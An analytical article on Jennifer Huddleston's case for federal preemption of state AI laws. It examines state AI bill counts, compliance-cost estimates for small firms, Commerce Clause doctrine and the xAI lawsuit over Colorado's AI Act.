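# Jennifer Huddleston's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

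## Huddleston's position and the number of state AI bills

Jennifer Huddleston is a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, D.C. She argues that Congress should set a single national policy for artificial intelligence (AI) that overrides conflicting state laws. Whether the states or the federal government should govern AI became a central dispute in American technology policy in 2025, when the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The dispute was still unresolved in December 2026.

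Huddleston has a law degree from the University of Alabama. According to the Cato Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston* page, she works on AI, antitrust, online speech and data privacy, and is particularly interested in how technology and administrative agencies affect each other. She was previously policy counsel at NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. Before that, according to NetChoice's *Jennifer Huddleston*, she directed technology policy at the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, and was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She was worried about differing state rules before the AI debate began. In a series on federalism for the Mercatus Center, she discussed the benefits of letting states make technology policy, and then how cooperation among states could reduce the drawbacks, before making the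 case for federal action.

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme law of the land." The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption in the AI debate as the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards. Congress can do this narrowly, by displacing only the state rules that contradict a federal one, or broadly, by barring states from regulating a whole subject. Huddleston wants preemption to prevent a *patchwork*, which is a set of state laws on one subject whose requirements differ from state to state. Fifty identical laws would not be a patchwork, however burdensome they were.

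Huddleston laid out most of her argument in September 2025, when the Justice Department and the National Economic Council asked the public which state laws harm the national economy. Huddleston (2025), in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, answered with data privacy, online speech and AI as her three examples. She returned to the main principles in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026). Put as steps, and with a post from late 2025 added, the argument runs as follows:

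1. State legislatures are considering AI bills in large numbers and have passed many of them, and the resulting laws differ.
2. A company that offers an AI product nationwide has to comply with all of these laws, and the cost weighs most on small firms.
3. AI is interstate by nature. Companies develop and sell it across state lines, so one state's rules, above all its rules on how a model is built, reach people in the others.
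4. Commerce among the states is a matter for Congress, so if AI needs regulation, Congress should supply it.
5. The federal law should preempt conflicting state laws and act as a ceiling, meaning that states may not go further. It should leave AI free by default and respond only to specific harms.

The "if" in the fourth step matters to Huddleston because she doubts that most worries about AI call for new law. She also leaves to the states their own governments' use of AI, police use, procurement, and laws against wrongs such as fraud and discrimination, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. These exceptions affect the first step because a good share of the bills that people count fall within them.

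### The counts

The figures come from Huddleston's late-2025 post for the Cato Institute. She wrote that states had to date considered over 1,000 AI bills and passed more than 160 laws. She described the laws as ranging from Colorado's rules on AI models, through rules on particular uses such as hiring, to studies of the technology's possible effects. Her post discusses a draft executive order on state AI laws as still unsigned. The draft leaked on November 19, according to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), and President Trump signed the final order on December 11, so her figures date from the weeks between.

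Several organizations count state AI bills, and their totals differ. The best-known totals come from MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for clients. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* uses a broad definition that includes bills on study committees, school budgets, self-driving cars, facial recognition and a "right to compute." The firm analyzed the laws of 2025 twice, in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) on November 21 and in *2025 State of State AI Policy* after the year's last signings. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) has a narrower count, limited to bills aimed at the private sector, which is reported in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, gives rounder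 numbers. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts enacted laws and lists those on data centers separately.

| Source | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2023 | under 200 | – |
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 |
| MultiState | 2025, to November 21 | 1,136 | 136 |
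| MultiState | 2025, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| IAPP, citing NCSL (private sector only) | 2025 | 589 | – |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | over 1,000 | roughly 100 |
| Babwah Brennen | 2025, full year | – | 159 |
| Babwah Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | – | 109 |

Huddleston did not seriously exaggerate by these counts. Her phrase "to date" and her mention of Colorado's 2024 law suggest that she meant a total over several years. If so, she undercounted, because MultiState's figures for 2024 and most of 2025 add up to about 1,770 bills and 235 laws. If she meant 2025 alone, her 160 laws are more than MultiState had found by then but almost exactly what Babwah Brennen found for the full year.

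Much of the difference between trackers' counts comes from what each accepts as an AI bill, which is why the NCSL's private-sector count for 2025 is about half of MultiState's total. Legislative procedure also affects the counts. Legislators in New York and several other states often introduce two companion bills to produce one law, and MultiState counts each New York pair as two introductions but, if it becomes law, one enactment. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over. In the other 21, a sponsor has to reintroduce the bill, and trackers count it again. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd years, so the 2025 counts cover regular sessions in four states that had none in 2026.

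Trackers differ just as widely for 2026. MultiState had counted more than 1,500 bills by March. On March 20 the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, reported 726 bills still pending or awaiting a governor's signature. The Future of Privacy Forum's policy director told the Associated Press that lawmakers had introduced more AI bills by June than in 2025, in a story ABC News ran as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

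Fewer state AI bills became law, even though more were introduced. Babwah Brennen counted 109 laws from 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 from 39 states at the same point in 2025. He thinks federal pressure may have kept some states from acting, though he found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money at stake. Legislatures that meet only in odd-numbered years could account for up to four of the ten states in that drop.

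The July figure understates the total for the year. California was not yet among the 29 states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that by mid-September the state's governor had signed several new bills on chatbots and independent audits, and more awaited his decision. On December 1 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, released a survey of the year. Nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

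### What the counts can show

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, centers on the point that most bills fail and so impose no obligations. Hayden was responding to the Trump administration, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, had cited 1,200 bills and spoken of fifty states going in fifty directions. He cited MultiState's November figures, which show that 136 of 1,136 bills, or 12%, became law in 2025, and that only 26 of those laws placed duties on private companies that build AI systems or use them in their business. The small number of laws binding private companies is stronger evidence against the argument from volume than the 12% pass rate, which is ordinary, since MultiState puts the average for state bills on all subjects below 15%.

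In MultiState's year-end breakdown, 67 of the 144 laws dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the person who makes or spreads them. Another 22 bound only government bodies, and 27 imposed no duties at all. The remaining 28 imposed specific mandates on private developers or deployers, and most of those covered only one trade or one use, such as health insurers' reviews of claims. The figure of 28 slightly understates how many laws bind companies, because a few deepfake laws do so too. Texas, for example, requires AI apps and websites to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

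Huddleston's own exceptions reduce her total further. The most common theme among the 2025 bills was the public sector's handling of AI, with 223 bills, according to the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*. She would leave most of that to the states. She would presumably also not object to many of the laws that extend an existing crime to cover AI, since she suggests that states clarify that using AI "does not absolve a bad actor." But she sees a problem with one group of seemingly harmless bills, those that set up sandboxes, which let a company try out a product under relaxed rules. If all fifty states had one and none recognized another's approval, she points out, a company would have to apply fifty times.

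Hayden then makes a stronger claim on thinner evidence. He examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, from 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers. That share, again 12%, depends on what is counted, as much as any headline about 1,000 bills does, because 43 of the 276 laws are budget measures, some of which fund things like university courses. The absolute numbers are more useful, and 12 states is far fewer than 50. Hayden also concludes that the laws express a consensus because they share concerns such as transparency, safety and accountability. But two states that both want transparency can still create a patchwork by requiring companies to make different disclosures, to different people, about different systems.

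Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who favors broad preemption, made almost exactly this observation in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). He conceded that the vast majority of 2025's bills were harmless and that few put new rules on AI development or use. Two weeks into 2026, he judged that this was no longer true. He found too many substantive bills to read with care, on liability, pricing, chatbots, child safety and other subjects, with several incompatible approaches to each. He found that the transparency label alone covered a New York bill that would make developers post the web address of every source of training data and a Missouri bill that would make anyone who shares an AI-modified image disclose that it was modified.

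Ball describes three ways state law can develop. States may converge on one standard. They may settle on a few models, in which case the strictest tends to become the national rule, as he says happened with data privacy. Or they may produce a true patchwork, which he thought possible and "perhaps even likely" for AI. But he based this view on bills he read in January, and most bills never become law. The laws states had passed by the autumn only partly support it.

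The case for preemption is strongest for chatbots. By July, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, and enacted 14, according to Babwah Brennen's count. Most of the new laws build on statutes that California and New York passed in 2025, with warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm. They differ on age checks and parental control, where Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter. Required reminders also vary. California's 2025 law has chatbots remind minors every three hours to take a break, while a Florida bill that Ball examined would have had them remind all users every 60 minutes that the chatbot is not human. The Future of Privacy Forum, which does not campaign against state law, calls the result an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape" in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation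 Tracker* (2026).

Laws on the most advanced AI models look more like Ball's second path. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that three states have such laws: California, New York and Illinois. California and New York require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, so a developer that complies with its law has already done much of what the other two require. States retreated from broad laws on algorithmic discrimination, meaning bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such laws, and Colorado sharply cut back its own, which is Huddleston's standard example of a harmful state law.

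Some supporters of preemption no longer rely on the number of state bills. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market R Street Institute, treats the spread of bad ideas from state to state as more worrying than the number of bills. This complaint differs from Huddleston's and partly conflicts with it, because states that copy one another end up with similar laws. Huddleston's writing contains both the worry that state rules will differ and the worry that they will be too burdensome. Counting bills cannot separate the two problems, and a strict federal law would solve only the problem of differing rules.

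The figure of over 1,000 bills is misleading as a description of existing law, because only dozens of laws bound private AI companies at the end of 2025. It is better evidence of where the states are heading, which is what most of Huddleston's wording is about. She refers to a "significant risk" and to preemption "before a patchwork creates problems." Events in 2026 support her claim about direction. In six months, states passed the 14 chatbot laws and at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. Hayden had put the total for the previous three years at 33. States passed the new laws while the White House was threatening to sue over state AI laws and to withhold federal money.

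## How differing state laws raise costs for small developers

A firm that offers a website or an AI product to people in a state often has to follow that state's law, even if it has no office there. Huddleston's argument about cost starts from this point, which she makes about data privacy in her comment to the Justice Department. She writes that a business's location often matters less than whether "enough consumers" from the state use its services. A startup in Ohio with customers in twenty states may therefore have twenty laws to follow.

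Each state AI law costs developers money because someone has to read it, work out whether it applies, change the product or the paperwork, and watch for amendments. Most of this work takes about as long for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million, so it is largely a fixed cost. Huddleston does not use that term, but her claim that a patchwork hurts "smaller players" most depends on it, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Some small firms will avoid certain states or drop a product, and others will never start. She thinks this can happen even to firms whose products would harm nobody. For privacy laws, she puts the added compliance cost at "tens of thousands of dollars," enough to keep many small businesses from running their own websites.

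Huddleston similarly objects that, without mutual recognition of state sandboxes, a firm would need separate approval in each state. Sandboxes are voluntary, though, so a firm that cannot afford fifty applications misses an opportunity but takes on no new obligation. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025), an essay by another supporter of preemption, adds that sandboxes in Utah or Texas are worth less if companies follow the strictest state's law anyway. It proposes a legal safe harbor for AI labs that join a federal sandbox or a qualifying state one.

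### A worked example

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much of the work of complying with one law also counts toward the others. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with one state's AI law costs $10,000 and that a firm has customers in 20 states with such laws. If none of the work carries over, the firm pays $200,000. If 80% of the first state's work carries over to every other state, the firm pays $10,000 for the first and $2,000 for each of the other 19, or $48,000 in total.

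| | No overlap | 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 20 states | $200,000 | $48,000 |
| Share of revenue, $1 million firm | 20% | 4.8% |
| Share of revenue, $1 billion firm | 0.02% | 0.0048% |
| Extra cost of 20 laws over one | $190,000 | $38,000 |

In general, if complying with the first state's law costs *c*, there are *n* states, and a share *s* of the first state's work serves each of the others, the total is *c* × (1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)). Overlap lowers the total, which may decide whether the small firm can pay at all, but the small firm still pays a thousand times the share of revenue that the large firm pays. The last row of the table matters for preemption because a single federal law with the same requirements would still cost $10,000.

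If one product cannot meet two states' demands, the firm has to build two versions or leave a state, and either can cost far more than a lawyer's time. The argument from cost therefore depends on how much the laws differ.

### The privacy estimates

In her comment, Huddleston cites estimates that the "current patchwork" of privacy laws will cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032, and that initial compliance with California's privacy law alone could exceed $55 billion.

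The trillion-dollar figure comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that itself favors preemption. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) scored each state for every year from 2003 to 2021 by counting how many of 15 privacy restrictions it had passed and adding a fraction of the number passed by other states. They multiplied this score by a measure of how heavily each industry uses data, based on its software spending per worker. Each additional point on the resulting scale was associated with about 0.39% lower industry earnings. Their regression controlled for the year, the industry and the size of the state's economy, but not for other lasting differences among states.

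They then applied this relationship to a scenario in which 32 states legislate within five years, 45 within ten and all 50 within fifteen. They based this pace on how quickly states adopted data breach laws. In this scenario, other states' laws would cost businesses $98 billion a year once 32 states have legislated and $112 billion a year once all 50 have. At those rates, the cost over ten years would be just over $1 trillion.

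ITIF's *Comments to the US Justice Department Regarding State Laws*, filed in the same inquiry as Huddleston's, describes the trillion-dollar estimate more precisely, as the annual cost "if all 50 states passed" comprehensive privacy laws. Only 20 states had them in January 2026, according to Crenshaw (2026), a senior vice president at the US Chamber of Commerce, so the estimate is not the cost of the current patchwork.

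The study is also weak evidence for Huddleston's specific claims. Its score counts restrictions whether or not they differ, so fifty identical laws would produce the same projected cost as fifty incompatible ones of equal strictness. Castro and colleagues also did not measure the laws' effect on small firms. They assigned businesses with fewer than 50 workers a share of the loss equal to their share of payroll, or $20 billion to $23 billion a year. That method assumes the burden is proportional to size, whereas Huddleston argues that small firms bear a disproportionate share. ITIF contrasts its total with the $6 billion annual cost of a "targeted" federal privacy law, so much of the saving could come from weaker requirements rather than from uniformity.

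California's $55 billion is a much rougher number, which Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) call a "back of the envelope" cost in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, a study for the state's attorney general. They assumed that 75% of California businesses would have to comply, and that each would initially pay between $50,000, for firms with fewer than 20 employees, and $2 million, for those with more than 500. They drew these costs from a survey of firms with at least 500 employees, although nearly 99% of the state's businesses are smaller, and they treated the result as an upper bound. Their estimates of how many businesses the law would cover ranged from 15,643 to 570,066, according to *California Estimates $55 Billion Initial Cost for State Businesses to Comply* (2019), a press release from ANA, an advertising trade group. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments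 on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* puts the actual costs higher than the estimate and the benefits lower.

Huddleston correctly describes the $55 billion as an initial cost, but Castro and colleagues cite it as an annual figure. They take its closeness to their own estimate for California, $46 billion a year, as a sign that their model is accurate. The two figures measure different things, so their closeness doesn't support the model.

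The California study lends some support to the claim about small firms. TechNet, a technology trade group, concluded from it that small businesses and startups would probably face higher compliance costs than other firms, presumably relative to their size. The study assumes costs of $5,000 per employee for a firm with 10 employees and $2,000 per employee for a firm with 1,000. But these assumptions concern only one state's law, so they cannot show how much each additional state law would add.

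The dollar figures carry over poorly to AI. Privacy laws reach businesses in almost every industry and require systems for finding, correcting and deleting customers' records. The state AI laws that bind private companies are fewer, and most cover a single product or use. The mechanism does carry over, and privacy is a useful guide to how much laws on one subject come to overlap. Crenshaw notes that most of the 20 states adopted Virginia's approach, with California and Maryland among the stricter exceptions. Roland-Holst and colleagues cite a survey in which 83% of companies subject to the European Union's privacy regulation expected to reuse some of their compliance work in California, though that figure does not show how much they could reuse. Still, privacy looks much closer to the table's right-hand column than to its left.

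### Evidence on AI rules

Direct evidence on AI laws comes largely from groups with an interest in the outcome. In November 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants Congress to override state AI laws, published estimates by Crenshaw and Richards (2025). They began with Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the Common Sense Institute had projected would make the state lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. They calculated that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. If productivity also fell by 1%, as the institute projected for Colorado, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

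These numbers are for a single strict rule in force everywhere, so they don't measure the cost of differing state laws. If they are right, they are an equally strong argument against a federal law with the same contents. Colorado has since replaced the law, which never took effect.

The Chamber's survey is closer to Huddleston's point. It found that 65% of small businesses were worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. When asked about complying with rules like Colorado's and California's, a third of owners said they would scale back their use of AI, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. These owners may not actually cut back, and their answers don't separate the effect of differing rules from the effect of strict ones.

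Crenshaw and Richards also put the cost of California's new rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions at nearly $16,000 a year per small business in the state. This is the nearest real counterpart to the $10,000 in the worked example, though only part of it concerns AI. They worry too about the 29.2 million small businesses outside California, including a coffee shop that wants to expand across state lines. Few coffee shops would be covered, because the privacy act behind the rules, as California passed it, applied only to businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, handled the data of 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices, or earned at least half their revenue from selling personal data.

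The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected the same package of rules to save businesses money. In its assessment of a draft, it estimated direct benefits to businesses averaging almost $19 billion a year over ten years. It estimated costs of $3.5 billion in the first full year and an average of about $1.08 billion a year, according to CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024). CalChamber, a business lobby, cites a report in which consultants accuse the agency of understating the costs and overstating the savings. Even if the agency's benefit figure is right, it does little to justify the rules on automated decisions, because the agency quantified only one benefit, a lower risk of cybercrime.

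Engine, an advocacy group for startups, provides legal detail rather than dollar figures. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine argues that the central problem for startups is inconsistency among state rules, more than any single rule. It warns that a startup may have to meet separate requirements in each of the dozen states where it has users.

Its examples from chatbot law support this better than the Chamber's projections do. Washington's law contains the usual disclosure and self-harm rules. Oregon lets individuals sue. Maine bans therapy chatbots, and a Georgia measure extends to chatbots embedded in other platforms, with no exemption. A startup can use one disclosure in every state, but it cannot sell a therapy chatbot in Maine no matter how much compliance work it has done elsewhere. The right to sue adds a risk that spending on compliance cannot fully eliminate.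 By Engine's account, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and let private plaintiffs seek $150,000 in damages. That is 15% of a year's revenue for the $1 million firm in the example. But Tennessee's law would alarm a startup just as much if all fifty states had copied it, so it shows the danger of a severe law more than the cost of differing ones.

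### Which small firms the laws reach

Critics of preemption doubt that the burden is serious. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, write that the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow." They argue that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have coped with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with European rules much stricter than any American state's. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* rejects such comparisons, arguing that regulating AI is nothing like regulating "pencils and pork bellies."

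The reply is weak on cost because it concerns large companies. Sanders and Schneier point out that the AI industry includes some of the most valuable companies in the world, but companies that large can absorb a fixed cost that would put a startup out of business. Cars and drugs are also awkward examples, since federal agencies set the main safety standards for both.

Size thresholds are a more direct answer to Huddleston. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $1 million firm in the example would have none of these duties. Large developers also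 benefit from overlap among the three laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the laws differ mainly in the agency in charge, whistleblower protections and the Illinois audit. Even AEI, whose scholars often favor light regulation, calls the transparency these laws require "the right starting point."

A threshold protects small developers only while it is set at the right level. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold that is too broad imposes needless rules on relatively benign models. A threshold based on a fixed number of operations will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, although the revenue test would still exempt small ones from the heaviest duties. Engine objects that rules designed for the largest models still affect the startups that build on them. That is plausible, since a developer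 could pass on its costs or withhold a model, but Engine does not quantify the effect.

Startups that build on someone else's model are *deployers*, and they have a much stronger complaint than small developers do. A firm that turns a purchased model into a tutor or a customer-service tool will never come near 10²⁶ operations, yet rules on chatbots, health care or hiring can apply to it directly. According to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, advocates of regulating models argue that their approach puts the cost of compliance on developers and leaves users of AI free, while rules on uses can be just as onerous and often more so.

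Huddleston calls state regulation of AI models "particularly problematic," but her argument about small firms is strongest against state rules on how AI is used. A chatbot startup could not escape those rules by avoiding a few Democratic states. Babwah Brennen found that of the 14 states that enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, Republicans controlled eight and Democrats six.

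## Why she regards AI as a matter for Congress

Besides objecting to the cost of state AI laws, Huddleston argues that they govern people outside the state. A company may design a model in California, train it in data centers in other states and sell it in all fifty, so one state's rules on how the model is built affect users in every state. In her comment to the Justice Department, Huddleston calls technologies like the internet and AI interstate, and even international, "by their very nature." She wants rules that affect interstate activity to come from Congress or from regulators with properly delegated authority, "and not California or Texas."

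### The strictest state as national regulator

The idea goes back to the Mercatus Center's *When States Get It Wrong and the Case for Federal Preemption*, the last essay in her series on federalism. The essay is undated, but she probably wrote it in 2018 or soon after. It includes a photograph from the 2018 State of the Union address. Huddleston also writes that Europe's privacy regulation, which took effect that May, "may become" global internet policy, and she mentions California's "attempt" at a privacy law, which passed that June.

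Huddleston argues that federalism can preserve markets by making states compete, but can also destroy them by adding a barrier at each state line. For products without natural borders, she says, the state with the most restrictive rules can become "a de facto national regulator" because companies want one set of standards for all users. She attributes this partly to the size of markets like California's and partly to the difficulty of excluding one state's residents or giving them different settings. She therefore expects the opposite of the race to the bottom that people often fear, in which states cut their rules to attract business.

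A company facing one strict state can follow that state's rule everywhere, build a separate version for the state, or leave the state. The strict rule becomes national when following it everywhere is cheaper than either alternative. Leaving California costs a company far more than leaving Colorado, which has under 2% of the country's population. The cost of a separate version varies even more. A company can have its chatbot remind only California users to take a break, so that rule need not spread. A state rule on how a company trains a model is more likely to spread, because a separate version may require training a second model. This is the best support for Huddleston's view that state rules on models are especially harmful.

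A single state rule can't fully cause both a patchwork and a loss of representation. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they no longer face a patchwork in practice. The remaining complaint is that users in Ohio live under a rule written by California legislators they can't vote against.

Huddleston writes in the essay that preemption makes the most sense when states "put artificial borders around a naturally interstate technology," for example, by requiring a self-driving car to get approval at every state line. But she considers it necessary only when decentralized rules create "more problems than mere inefficiency." She quotes Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, who warns that preemption concentrates power and is hard to do without enlarging the federal government.

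### Three claims about the Constitution and policy

In her 2025 comment, Huddleston asserts that Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws and should use it. She does not claim there that the Constitution already invalidates such laws, which is a separate argument easily confused with the other two.

Congress's power is the easiest of these to establish. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States." The Supreme Court reads this to cover goods and services that cross state lines, the means by which they travel, and local economic activity that in aggregate substantially affects interstate commerce. Selling access to a model over the internet falls within even a narrow reading. Huddleston distrusts the broadest reading, and in the Mercatus essay she gives *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own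 farm, as an example of possible "clear federal overreach." She doesn't need *Wickard* to justify preempting state rules on commercial models, though she might need it for an AI tool that a hospital built and used only within its own state.

The claim that the Constitution already forbids some state AI laws rests on the Dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, courts strike down some state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted. In the essay, Huddleston writes that it stops states from "creating protectionist regimes," but not that it invalidates state technology laws in general. In the 2025 comment, the only existing preemption she claims is for online speech, under Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites' decisions about what users may post. Her closing remark that technology policies are "best and constitutionally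 handled at a federal level" could mean either that Congress has the power to set them or that states do not. The first is more likely, because she asks Congress to act in the same sentence.

The R Street Institute goes further and thinks many of the state AI measures proposed or passed in 2025 will probably violate constitutional principles. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, including those that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce."

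Such challenges are hard to win. Few state AI laws openly favor local companies, and for laws that treat local and out-of-state companies alike, courts use a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law survives the test unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Courts also ask whether the state could achieve the same thing with less effect on other states. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, so that buyers would know where they came from, instead of trucking them to a packing shed just across the border in California. The grower would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor.

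*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made these cases even harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so the ban mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not control commerce beyond its borders, and all nine justices rejected that as a general rule. They also lost under *Pike*, five to four. Some of the majority thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Others thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty. The *Pike* test remains in force because six justices still accepted it for laws that do not discriminate.

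The pork case closely resembles the situation Huddleston describes, in which a large state's rules for its own market change what producers do everywhere. After *Ross*, that effect alone does not make a law unconstitutional. It is a reason to go to Congress, which could regulate the pork trade and preempt state law, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out in the Court's opinion. *Ross* therefore weakens the claim that state AI laws are already void. It also strengthens the practical case for preemption, because opponents of an evenhanded state law can seldom count on a court to strike it down. Thierer likewise told the House Judiciary Committee that Congress should not wait for courts to sort out which state AI laws are unconstitutional.

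### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination illustrates these claims. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and to disclose those risks to customers, the public and the attorney general. The Act also required risk-management policies and impact assessments, and each violation could cost $20,000.

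Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI bill in May 2024 but warned that a "patchwork across the country" of state rules could hamper innovation. A year later he and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked legislators to delay it until January 2027. In August 2025 legislators moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, without changing its contents.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over Colorado's Act. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains claims about free speech, vagueness and equal protection, as well as two under the Commerce Clause. One of these two relies on a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Ross* decision, where Justice Gorsuch distinguished laws like California's from a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Colorado's Act protected any Colorado resident,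 and xAI argues that it did so wherever the resident was. If a health company in another state used xAI's model, Grok, to make a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan, xAI says it could be liable in Colorado for something that happened entirely elsewhere. The other Commerce Clause claim applies the *Pike* test. xAI argues that it would have to alter Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, for benefits that the legislature never documented and that existing discrimination laws already provide.

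The visiting patient is a good example, but the Act covered only developers that did business in Colorado. xAI acknowledges that it has customers and many registered users there, so it does have a connection to the state. A court might also avoid the problem by reading the Act more narrowly. The complaint about nationwide changes is weaker after *Ross*, because the pork producers made much the same argument and lost.

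No court has decided any of this. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act on April 24, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes as the Trump administration's first litigation against state AI regulation. But the department argued that the Act violated equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and did not base its intervention on interstate commerce. It may have chosen that ground for procedural reasons, since the Civil Rights Act gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases.

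Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement, citing both sides' agreement and the savings in time and expense. The judge made no constitutional finding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the order bars Colorado from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

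Colorado then replaced the law. Polis signed the new one on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Instead, it sets requirements on transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general scheduled an October 26 hearing on rules to implement the new law, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request its injunction, and the court's docket showed no request by mid-November.

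Colorado therefore provides no precedent for the claim that the Constitution already forbids state AI laws. Its original law is more useful to Huddleston as an example of state legislation that would have had effects beyond the state's borders. Her critics can cite the revision as an example of a state correcting itself. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but lawmakers had been working on a revision since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and the new bill had broad support from both parties.

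### Limits on how Congress can preempt

Even when Congress has power over a subject, the Constitution limits how it can use that power. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may not order a state legislature to refrain from passing a law, just as it may not order one to pass a law. To count as preemption, a federal law must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors instead of states. A law that only barred states from regulating AI would risk being struck down for the same reason as the betting law.

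Congress can probably avoid this problem by drafting the law carefully. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is also worded as a ban on state legislation, covering airlines' rates, routes and services. In *Murphy*, the Court treated it as valid preemption because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to decide these matters without state interference. Congress could give AI developers a similar right, or set duties for them and override state laws that add to those duties. But the airline law is much narrower than a ban on state AI regulation. The Institute for Law & AI compares the ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 to preempting every state law on airplanes.

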